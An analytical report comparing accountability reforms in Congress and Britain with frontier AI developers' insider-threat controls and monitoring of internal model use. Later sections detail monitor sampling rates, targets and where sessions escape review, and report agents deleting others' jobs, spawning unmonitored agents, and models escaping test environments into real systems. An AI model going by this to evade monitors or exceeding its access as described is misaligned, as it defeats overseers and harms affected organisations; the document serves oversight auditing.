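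*Relief Rally* (Belmont and colleagues, 2020) used the reports that the STOCK Act required to compare the shares senators bought from 2012 to early 2020 with shares of similar-sized companies in the same industries. The senators' shares did slightly worse over the one, three and six months after purchase. Eggers and Hainmueller had already found poor returns from before the Act passed, so the Act may not explain this result.

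Those averages may hide suspicious results among the most powerful members. *'Captain Gains' on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compared members who became congressional leaders with similar members who didn't. The two groups had similar returns before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders outperformed their matches by as much as 47 percentage points a year. The leaders did better when their party controlled the chamber, and they tended to sell shares before regulators acted against the companies. High returns don't prove that anyone broke the law, and only about twenty leaders traded both before and after promotion, so a few very successful investors could account for much of the gap.

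Attempts to replace disclosure with a ban have not yet succeeded. In July 2026 the House voted 232 to 198 to stop members, their spouses and dependent children from buying individual shares. They could have kept shares they already owned, and sold them after at least seven days' public notice. The penalty would have been the greater of $2,000 or 10 percent of the trade, plus any net gain, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). This personal penalty is far larger than $200, but the ethics committees would still have imposed it.

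On 30 September, Senate Democrats blocked the lawmakers' stock trading bill, to which Republicans had added a voter photo ID requirement. The vote was 53 to 47, seven short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026). On 4 December, House Republicans unveiled a version that also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. They expect a vote next week, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). Democrats, who take over the House in January, promise a comprehensive ban of their own.

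### MPs' expenses in Britain

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the House of Commons as an institution, and from 2005 journalists used it to ask for details of MPs' expenses. In 2007 David Maclean, a Conservative MP, introduced a bill to take both Houses of Parliament out of the Act, arguing that this would protect constituents' letters. The Commons passed the bill by 96 votes to 25, but no member of the House of Lords would sponsor it, and it lapsed.

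The requests continued through the courts, and in May 2008 the High Court ordered the Commons to release detailed claims by a group of MPs. The government proposed another exemption in January 2009 but withdrew it within days. The Commons was preparing an edited release when the *Daily Telegraph* obtained the full files and began publishing them that May. The leak exposed MPs who had switched the home they claimed for. The official version, released in June, would have hidden this because addresses were blacked out.

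Parliament created the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority that summer. It took over expenses after the 2010 election and later gained the power to set MPs' pay. MPs can claim only under its rules, and it publishes their claims. A separate compliance officer can investigate an MP and order repayment. After a review of past claims, MPs were asked to return more than £1 million. Some MPs went to prison, including Elliot Morley, a former minister who had claimed for a mortgage he had already paid off. He and others had argued that parliamentary privilege protected them from prosecution, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that it didn't cover expenses claims.

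MPs complained about the new system, and in December 2010 the Commons passed a motion calling for a simpler one, but the authority survived. Its independence has also benefited MPs. In 2015 it gave them a large pay rise that the party leaders had opposed. The authority resisted disclosing its own records. It published typed summaries of claims but refused to release copies of receipts until the Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2015.

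### What separates the reforms

The table applies the tests of coverage, review, consequence and control to each reform as it works now.

| | Congressional Accountability Act | STOCK Act | UK expenses reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Members' offices, for eleven laws; no duty to keep injury or personnel records | Trades by members, spouses and dependent children | All MPs' pay and expenses |
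| Review | Independent hearing officers and courts, but usually only after a claim | Public reports that are hard to search; ethics committees made up of members | An outside authority checks and publishes claims |
| Consequence | Members repay for their own harassment or retaliation, but not for most other discrimination | Usually $200 for a late report, which a committee can waive | Refused claims, repayment, prosecution for fraud |
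| Control | The board has protection from dismissal, but Congress approves most of its regulations | Members decide how to publish and enforce | The authority writes the rules; a committee chaired by the Speaker reviews its budget |

The 1995 Act and the expenses reform have both lasted, and their clearest difference from the STOCK Act is that each has a named enforcer outside the chain of command. Members of Congress enforce the STOCK Act's reporting rules against one another, and they weakened its disclosure provisions almost at once. Neither of the outside enforcers is fully independent, since legislators can still change the law or cut their budgets. But legislators would have to do so in public, and they can't tell an official to drop a case.

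All three reforms explicitly cover the people at the top, so naming them is not enough to make a rule work. It does stop them from arguing that the rule never applied to them, which was unclear for insider trading before 2012.

Records that outsiders could read mattered most in Britain, where journalists found abuses that the Commons' own fees office had let through. Congress's 1995 Act held for 23 years with far less openness, which suggests that a rule can survive without public records, but their absence made it harder to tell whether the Act worked. The Act was also in no danger of repeal before 2018, when Congress first made members repay harassment settlements. But people have little reason to obey a rule if they face no personal penalty for breaking it.

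A standing duty to list the remaining exemptions has the weakest support, because only the 1995 Act has one and Congress has ignored much of the list for decades. The list was still useful when pressure for reform came, because it gave reformers a tested set of proposals. The 2018 amendments adopted four of the board's old recommendations, including compulsory training, which it had first proposed in 2010, and the posting of notices, which it had proposed in 1998.

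These cases can suggest what to look for in a company, but they can't prove that the five features cause a reform to hold. Two of the three come from the same legislature, and all are famous, so less famous reforms that lasted or failed might show a different pattern. The features also come from the same cases that seem to support them. And the STOCK Act may have struggled partly because insider trading is harder to prove than a false mortgage claim.

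Each reform also needed outside pressure. An election pledge forced the 1995 vote, #MeToo led to the 2018 amendments, and a leak ended MPs' control of their expenses. A television exposé pushed Congress to pass the STOCK Act, but public attention soon moved on. Seventeen months after the broadcast, both chambers approved the cutback in two days, without a recorded vote.

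## Checking insider-threat controls on model weights and secrets

An exemption from a company's security controls may exist only as a setting on one person's account, unlike a lawmaker's exemption, which is written into law. A written policy is therefore weaker evidence that the controls apply to everyone than a list of who can access which weights and secrets. A test in which someone senior tries to bypass a control and fails is stronger evidence than either.

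The controls protect the model weights and company secrets such as training methods, source code, unreleased plans and passwords. A frontier model's weights can fill several terabytes, but a training method may fit in an email.

### How the controls work, and how to check them

Before giving an applicant access, the company checks their identity, work history and conflicts of interest, and it should check again when they move to a more sensitive job. For staff, an auditor would want the list of roles that require vetting and the date of each holder's last check. A vendor may have hired the contractors, so the auditor needs the vendor's files as well as its contract. Founders and directors are easy to miss because they may never have gone through the normal hiring process. Vetting also goes out of date, because someone can pass every check and receive an offer from a foreign government a year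 later.

*Least privilege* means that each account can reach only what its owner needs for current work. Its opposite is *standing access*, permission that stays open even when the owner isn't using it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. To check which groups follow least privilege, an auditor would export the permissions from the system itself and list every account that can read the weights, with its owner's job title, the reason for access and the date access ends. If the list includes a founder who last ran an experiment years ago, the company isn't applying least privilege to founders.

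Anthropic used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has instead promised them to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents merit "greater internal compartmentalization", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Two-party authorisation guards against theft by people who need access, because a thief would need an accomplice or a careless colleague to approve the request. An auditor can use the approval log to check whether the rule works at every rank, as long as the log includes refusals and the total number of requests. If approvers refuse one in ten requests from engineers but have never refused a vice-president, they may be approving senior people's requests without scrutiny. The auditor should also have an administrator try to approve their own request and then try to switch off the requirement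 alone, since an administrator who can do either is exempt in practice.

Limits on outbound data slow or block copying. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the network allows only 10 megabits a second, copying them takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A network limit applies to everyone whose traffic crosses it unless they are exempt, so the auditor needs the list of exceptions. A good test is to send a dummy file of the same size from an executive's account and see whether the network stops it. The limits do little to protect small secrets and nothing to stop someone who memorises a training method.

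Machine monitoring covers laptops, servers and the software on them. Anthropic allows only pre-approved programs to run on employees' devices, and only company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. It also collects logs centrally so that software can flag unusual patterns. Devices that aren't monitored, such as a director's own tablet, are a likely gap. An auditor can compare the inventory of monitored devices with the list of everyone who can log in, including contractors, directors and executives' assistants. The auditor can then trigger a harmless alarm on one device from each group to see whether anyone responds, and how fast.

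An investigation starts when an alert or a tip-off gives the company a reason to look at a particular person. Investigators preserve the logs, suspend access, question colleagues and decide whether to call the police. Whether investigations cover executives depends on who can open and close a case. A company could produce a written rule that sends cases about executives to the board or an outside law firm, and a count of past cases by rank. If it has had no cases about executives, it can run an exercise in which the alert concerns the chief executive's account. The security team should follow the rule without calling the chief executive for instructions.

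### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic applies a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its more capable models. The ASL-3 security standard defines which attackers the company must be able to resist. At first, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees under a government's control. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

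Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. On that reasoning, the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about an AI sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft. The argument about weapons has a gap, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic gave no estimate of how likely a jailbreak or a theft was to cause this.

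A footnote in the February 2026 *Risk Report* defines "sophisticated", which the changelog entry leaves undefined. The term covers any insider who has lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or who "can request time-limited access" to them. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill or rank, Anthropic in effect excluded everyone with an authorised route to the weights from the standard. That exclusion applies even to a junior engineer who can ask for an hour's access, but not to a founder who has no route to the weights.

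These people are still subject to controls such as two-party authorisation, which applies to anyone who requests the weights. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop a determined thief among them. In 2025 it said the risk didn't warrant such protection, but by February 2026 it said instead that the protection would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

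Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that month. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, recommends much more for AI systems that could replace all of a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer with such systems should be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help from them in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Because the policy mentions the CEO explicitly, the CEO can't be exempted by omission, as Congress was from workplace safety law.

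But the passage is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to require a strong safety argument along the same lines if it builds such a system and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Its own plan at that level is an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The plan doesn't exempt senior people or specifically mention them.

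An OpenAI spokesperson said in November that the company invests heavily in protection against attacks from insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The reported statement does not define "insiders".

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks for managing severe risks. A reader can check each one in the same way, by looking for the attackers the company says it can resist, a definition of "insider", and any mention of contractors, founders or the chief executive. A promise to stop "non-state actors", for instance, leaves unclear whether the term includes an employee acting alone.

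### Anthropic's security work in 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic explained on 31 August that it had concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls couldn't handle.

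Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

The results Anthropic lists include fewer accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The February report had described limits on transfer speed, which make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Under the new default, someone must open a route before sending data out, and an auditor can count these exceptions. Other changes make internal services verify one another's identity and make unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier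 to see.

All this is good evidence of effort, since few companies would stop building new features for show. It is weaker evidence of how widely access was cut, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, or say whether senior people lost access too. It does say that it reduced both human and automated accounts, which matters because an executive who gives up personal access could still reach the same files through an AI agent that kept its access.

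### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port about two days earlier. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted, and his trial starts on 20 January, as Constantin reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

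The room had no camera when the device was put there. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although the Associated Press counted about half a dozen occasions. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software, he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and he was not authorized to enter it.

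OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October it recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag left in a printer room and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, which they removed. After he got the bag back, he sent the company a list of stolen items that included cash and sunglasses but not the board.

Investigators also found that someone had used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building a recorder, encrypting its memory card and making a second and third unit. The account shared identifiers with his own. Prosecutors have not charged his wife. Court documents don't make clear whether the chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT.

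Other evidence came from an AI agent OpenAI provides to employees. Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked it about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where leadership and outside partners met. One request was "can you list today's meeting in this room", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which cites the BBC. Reuters reports, citing a court filing, that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI had restricted who could use the room, but an engineer could apparently still look up much about who met there.

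OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and identify the employee, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI fired him, referred the case to the FBI, and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt the files on the device's memory card, so it is unknown whether the device captured any conversation.

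Alfozan's motive is disputed. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over.

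If the allegations are true, OpenAI had enough records to identify one of its engineers within days, and it acted on them. But there is no public evidence that any review of those records alerted the company before staff found the device, two weeks after the last of the reported questions about rooms. Gioino asked OpenAI whether those questions had alerted it before the discovery, and OpenAI had not answered when the article appeared.

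The case also provides little evidence about whether the same controls cover leadership. The investigation protected executives, and nobody had to examine a superior's messages or ask a suspect for permission to continue. The same cameras and logs might catch an executive who misused secrets, but this case doesn't test that. It doesn't test the controls on model weights either, because nobody accuses Alfozan of trying to copy them.

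### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device didn't surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had raised security concerns, including with top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

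They complained mainly about how much people could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or *monorepo*. Anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Broad access also makes monitoring harder, because opening an unfamiliar project doesn't look suspicious when any engineer may open any project.

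Outsiders can exploit such access. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how friendly researchers from the security startup Hacktron got from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in under 72 hours, through an employee's compromised account. They proposed one harmless code change and stopped without reading the source code.

In response, OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and none of the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson said recent actions show the security programme "doing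 its job".

The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI may have guarded its weights well while leaving too many research secrets open to its staff. But the sources are anonymous, and former employees may not know the current settings. A list of who can open the separate repositories would be better evidence than either account, and would also show whether executives have access to all of them by default.

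Another problem is that the leaders who received the reported warnings also decided how much security work the company would do. In a separate case, two employees emailed top executives about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The executives said the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Insider-threat software would be unlikely to flag such a decision, because the executives had the authority to make it.

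### Signs of a weak programme

Some weaknesses are visible in the written policy before anyone tests the controls. If a policy mentions "insiders" without defining them, the company can later say it never meant founders or a vendor's staff. A clear definition can also exclude the people who matter most, as Anthropic's footnote does, but readers can at least see the exclusion and dispute it.

Standing access for senior people is another warning sign. An early engineer who becomes an executive may keep every permission from earlier jobs, because nobody is responsible for removing them and doing so could be awkward. Companies need a way in when systems fail and the usual approvers are asleep, but they can provide it through a sealed emergency account that alerts several people whenever someone opens it. The executive's everyday account then doesn't need access to the weights.

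An insider-threat programme is hard to trust if the company can't count the exceptions to its controls. For each exception, the company should know who has it, who approved it, why, and when it ends. If access to weights requires two approvals, the company should be able to say how often people bypassed that rule last quarter and how many of them were executives. If a large company reports no bypasses, an auditor should check whether it was recording them.

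## Checking whether staff use of models is logged and reviewed

Most employees of a frontier developer never need the model weights, but they may use the model all day. Logging that use meets only the test of coverage, and a person or a model still has to review the logs. Storing logs is easier than reviewing them, so a company can log nearly everything and review very little. A company that says only that it "monitors" staff use could mean that it reviews the logs or just that it keeps them.

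### One session, from prompt to reviewer

Anthropic has described its system in enough detail to trace a single session. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow data-processing script. The agent runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that carries out the model's requests to run commands or change files and sends back the results. Each request is a *tool call*, and the agent might make sixty in an hour. At each step the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, and the model returns a *completion*, its next output. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, the completion includes that reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking.

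If the company logs that kind of use, its servers store the records for two Claude models to monitor offline. AI control researchers, who study how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm, read the most worrying cases. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), when they find strange behaviour, someone reports it on the company's internal Slack and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

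A session can drop out at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | How a session drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Anthropic stores prompts and completions | The company doesn't log that account or that kind of use |
| Sampling | Software chooses which records the monitors read | The employee or the use is outside the system, or the software happens to pick none of the calls |
| Monitor | A model reads the record and flags problems | The monitor misses the problem, or has instructions to look for a different one |
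| Filter | Software discards false alarms and ranks the rest | It discards a real case or ranks it too low |
| Human reader | Researchers read about 50 cases a week | A researcher misjudges the case or decides not to pursue it |

Reviewers can't recover a session that was never logged, but if a session was logged and then dropped at a later stage, they can still read it a month afterwards, as long as Anthropic keeps the record and someone has a reason to open it.

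### How much Anthropic samples

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July, as The Next Web notes. Two bloggers have summarised its account of internal monitoring, and their figures agree. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi condenses the text, and ai.rud.is lists the rates in a table.

One monitor reads only completions, and only those with extended thinking. It reads all of them from the most common agent scaffolds, and 5 percent of the others that show signs of tool use. The other monitor also reads prompts. Its main sample, drawn from the most common coding scaffolds, is 25 percent of the calls in which the agent might do something with real effects, such as running a command. It reads 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02 percent of all traffic, though not consistently. It also reads everything the completion-only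 monitor flags.

According to the April update, both monitors cover "most internal users", which could mean 55 percent of staff or 95 percent. The update also doesn't identify the rest, and who they are matters more here than how many there are. An auditor would need a list of the unmonitored accounts, with each owner's job and the reason for the exclusion.

Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, although thezvi reports that it logs most of that traffic. This is the clearest case of use that the company logs but doesn't routinely review. If the exclusion covers writing, planning and analysis, it would apply to much of what lawyers, recruiters and managers do with a model, and to less of what engineers do. It could then leave senior people's sessions largely unreviewed, even without mentioning rank. To check this, an auditor would have to ask which uses Anthropic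 excludes and count the affected sessions by job.

### Changes during 2026

Anthropic described its internal monitoring four times between February and August.

| | February | April | 14 August | 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Claude Code | Common agent scaffolds, with small samples of other traffic | Much the same, leaving out some non-coding use | Adds most other internal use of frontier agents |
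| People covered | Over 90% of employees | Most internal users | Most internal users | No figure |
| Main sample that includes prompts or commands | At least 10% of code edits and commands | 25% of calls with actions, from common scaffolds | 25% of calls with possibly consequential actions, from common coding scaffolds | No figure |
| Read by people each week | About 20 transcripts | About 50 | About 50 | No figure |

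In February the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Automated steps cut these down, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By April the number of transcripts had risen to 50 a week for the whole company. Models therefore do nearly all the review, and what a person sees depends largely on the instructions those models follow.

The February report also shows why Anthropic can't leave review to the people using the agents. Claude Code usually asks its user to approve an unfamiliar command before running it. Anthropic says this check appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the request, probably because users see malicious commands so rarely that they stop looking closely. A majority of users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. And the check can't stop a user who is misbehaving,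 because that user gives the approval.

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage" and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The extension narrows the gap between what Anthropic logs and what it reviews, but it is unclear by how much, because the company would "cover" a kind of use whether it read a quarter of the calls or one in 5,000.

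### Agents outside the system

An Anthropic employee's AI agent deleted other people's computing jobs on a sensitive company cluster, and the monitors didn't cover that employee's AI use. The ai.rud.is summary states that Anthropic didn't log the employee's AI use, while the thezvi summary states only that Anthropic didn't monitor it. With a log, an investigator could have read the agent's instructions and its reasoning just before it deleted the jobs. Anthropic admits it can't confirm what the agent intended, which suggests that no usable log survived.

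The employee's agent also started other agents, which were not monitored either. Exempting one person can therefore exempt every agent working on that person's behalf, so a count of exempt employees would understate how much work goes unreviewed.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. According to the August report, though, offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use on clusters with very sensitive resources. The extension two weeks later may have narrowed that gap. An auditor could check whether a gap remains in an afternoon by comparing the list of people who can start jobs on those clusters with the list of monitored accounts. Any name that appears only on the first list needs an explanation, whoever it belongs to.

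### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic's tests of its own models show that a problem can be logged long before anyone notices it. In April, the offline monitoring of staff use didn't cover most evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, though Anthropic logged most of them. It also logged every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for doing tasks well, and used separate monitors for training. Anthropic later said that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, although it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time.

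In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet.

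The log made that search possible, which is a good argument for storing far more than anyone plans to read. But the search began only because another company had reported a problem. By then, the transcripts had been stored for months without adequate review. Evidence of an employee's misconduct could likewise go unnoticed in a log until a colleague complained or a journalist called.

### What the monitors look for

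A monitor finds only what its instructions describe. thezvi lists the targets as of August:

- serious violations of what the user wanted, or deceiving the user
- weakening Anthropic's security, or AI safety more broadly
- deliberately sabotaging the assigned task
- making the model or other agents harder to observe
- anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of a later model

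Most items on this list describe a model working against its user. An agent that copies a rival team's confidential results because an employee asked it to, as in the earlier example, doesn't clearly match any of them. A monitor that follows the list would be unlikely to flag the session, even if it read the whole transcript.

The second item could catch some people as well as models. An agent that disables an alarm weakens security whether or not an employee told it to, and a monitor that also reads the prompt could trace the instruction to the person who wrote it. But the system is most likely to notice human misconduct that resembles the behavior of a dangerous AI. A developer would mostly have to detect fraud, snooping on colleagues or leaks of business plans in other ways, such as through security monitoring of staff devices.

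Anthropic chose this scope deliberately. The April update excludes "intentional misuse" from the threats it assesses, and the August description of internal monitoring is in a chapter on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers would find unethical or unacceptable. Anthropic's published findings have the same focus. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups recent cases into four kinds, and in each of them Claude did something it shouldn't have, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. These findings are useful for understanding the model, but they can't show how often employees ask for things they shouldn't, because Anthropic wasn't counting such requests.

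Adding human misconduct to the list would be easy, since the monitors already read some of the prompts, but handling the results would be harder. A Slack thread is a sensible place to report a misbehaving model, but reporting a colleague there could warn a guilty employee and would expose an innocent one to gossip. The researchers who read the flagged sessions are experts on AI behaviour and may have no authority to question anyone. A pipeline for reporting staff would need a private route to investigators, rules about which private matters the researchers must ignore, and a separate route for cases where the employee outranks the investigator.

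Employees also know more than the model does about the weak points in Anthropic's protections. In April, Anthropic conceded that these protections relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", because a model unaware of the weak points is unlikely to exploit them. Anthropic redacted the weak points from the public version but made the full text available to its technical employees. This is reasonable, since staff who can read about a flaw can help fix it. But it means that Anthropic's confidence that the system can catch a model doesn't carry over to a well-informed employee.

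### The odds that a monitor reads a session

Sampling rates are hard to interpret until they are turned into odds. Suppose a monitor reads each call with probability *p*, and its choice for one call doesn't affect its choice for any other. The chance that it skips a given call is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it skips all *n* calls in a session is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it reads at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the rates in Anthropic's reports, the formula gives:

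| Sampling rate | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

At 25 percent, the monitor will probably read some of even a short piece of agent work. At 0.2 percent, it takes about 350 calls for the monitor to have an even chance of reading at least one, and about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance. If two employees made the same hundred requests through different software, with traffic sampled at these two rates, the monitor would almost certainly read something from one of them and probably nothing from the other.

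The table understates what a monitor sees in one respect, because the prompt of each call normally includes the earlier conversation. If an instruction is repeated in five further calls, the monitor has six chances to read it. A monitor that samples 25 percent of calls then has an 82 percent chance of reading the instruction at least once. This helps to explain why, according to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the monitor that reads prompts, even though that monitor samples only a quarter of the calls with possibly consequential actions.

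The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. Imagine that a company samples 10 percent of calls from ninety employees and none from ten others. Over ten calls, each of the ninety has a 65 percent chance of review, while the other ten have no chance, however much they use the model. Applying the formula to the average rate of 9 percent would wrongly give everyone a 61 percent chance. A company can therefore have a reasonable average rate and never review the group that matters most. One software setting can also remove a whole group's records, as happened to the filter records for Anthropic's contractors.

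Dependence can also help, because the other monitor always reads a session that the completion-only monitor flags. Suspicious sessions therefore get more attention than the table indicates. This mainly helps when the model's own output looks bad.

The monitor can also read a bad call without detecting the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that it reads 25 percent of calls, flags 80 percent of the bad ones it reads, and passes them to a filter that keeps 40 percent of real problems. If only one call in a ten-call session is bad, it has an 8 percent chance of reaching a researcher. If all ten are bad and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one reaches a researcher is 57 percent, while the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94 percent.

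The low figure for the filter is plausible. thezvi reports that Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. When Anthropic investigated faulty training tasks, it found that human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which kept the faulty tasks in use for longer.

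*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, sets out Anthropic's answer to the low odds of catching harm in any one session. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times. Several of those attempts will take place in monitored sessions, the monitors will probably catch at least one, and Anthropic can then limit the damage. This is a reasonable argument about a model, because the same model runs in thousands of sessions and a bad habit should show up in many of them. The argument is much weaker for a person, because an employee may misuse a model only once, and Anthropic learns nothing about that employee by catching a different one.

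### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for logging all of the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs. This is the only monitoring plan described here that explicitly makes employees' conduct a target of review, and not just something the logs happen to record.

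The deadline is less than four weeks away, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly how close it is to meeting the goal. In late November, it still listed the goal as open. The dated updates on the page don't mention it, although they record progress on several others. In October, for instance, Anthropic reported finishing a project on automated attacks against its own safeguards nearly three months early. It also retired a goal about checking its training against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. thezvi found only marginal progress in August on the group of goals that includes "eyes on everything".

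The work may have continued even though the updates don't mention it, and the August extension of monitoring looks like a step towards the goal. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal. The project on automated attacks had a clear test: the system had to find flaws at least as serious as those found by the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists that test beside the result. The title of the monitoring goal commits Anthropic only to moving "toward" the state it describes, and the summary doesn't specify how much activity the records must include. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. Training a new model surely counts, but an executive's use of an unreleased model to prepare for a board dispute may not count as AI development at all.

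If Anthropic announces in January that it has succeeded, a few figures would make the claim much easier to judge: the number of accounts still not logged, the sampling rate for each group of staff, and the number of cases about human conduct that reached an investigator.

Another project on the roadmap might help check whether the log is complete. Anthropic reported in October that it now signs all the text its models produce internally, which lets it verify that the text came from a particular set of weights. A signature doesn't identify the employee who made the request. But if Anthropic counted the signed outputs and found more than its log recorded, it would know that the log had missed some use. Anthropic hasn't described using the signatures this way.

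### Other developers

Court documents in the recording-device case cite questions that the accused engineer allegedly typed into an internal AI agent, so OpenAI apparently logged at least one employee's use of one internal tool. The case doesn't show whether the company keeps the same records for its executives.

Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a pilot assessment by the AI evaluation group METR early this year, but xAI did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside those four companies might be misaligned. Taking part shows some willingness to let outsiders examine internal use, but the assessment again covered the agents' conduct, so a company could do well in it without ever having checked what its employees ask the agents to do.

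If any of these companies says it logs internal use, it should specify whether the log holds full prompts or only the time and account, how long it keeps the logs, and which employees and tools it leaves out. If it says it reviews that use, it should also give the sampling rate, what reviewers look for, and how many sessions people read.

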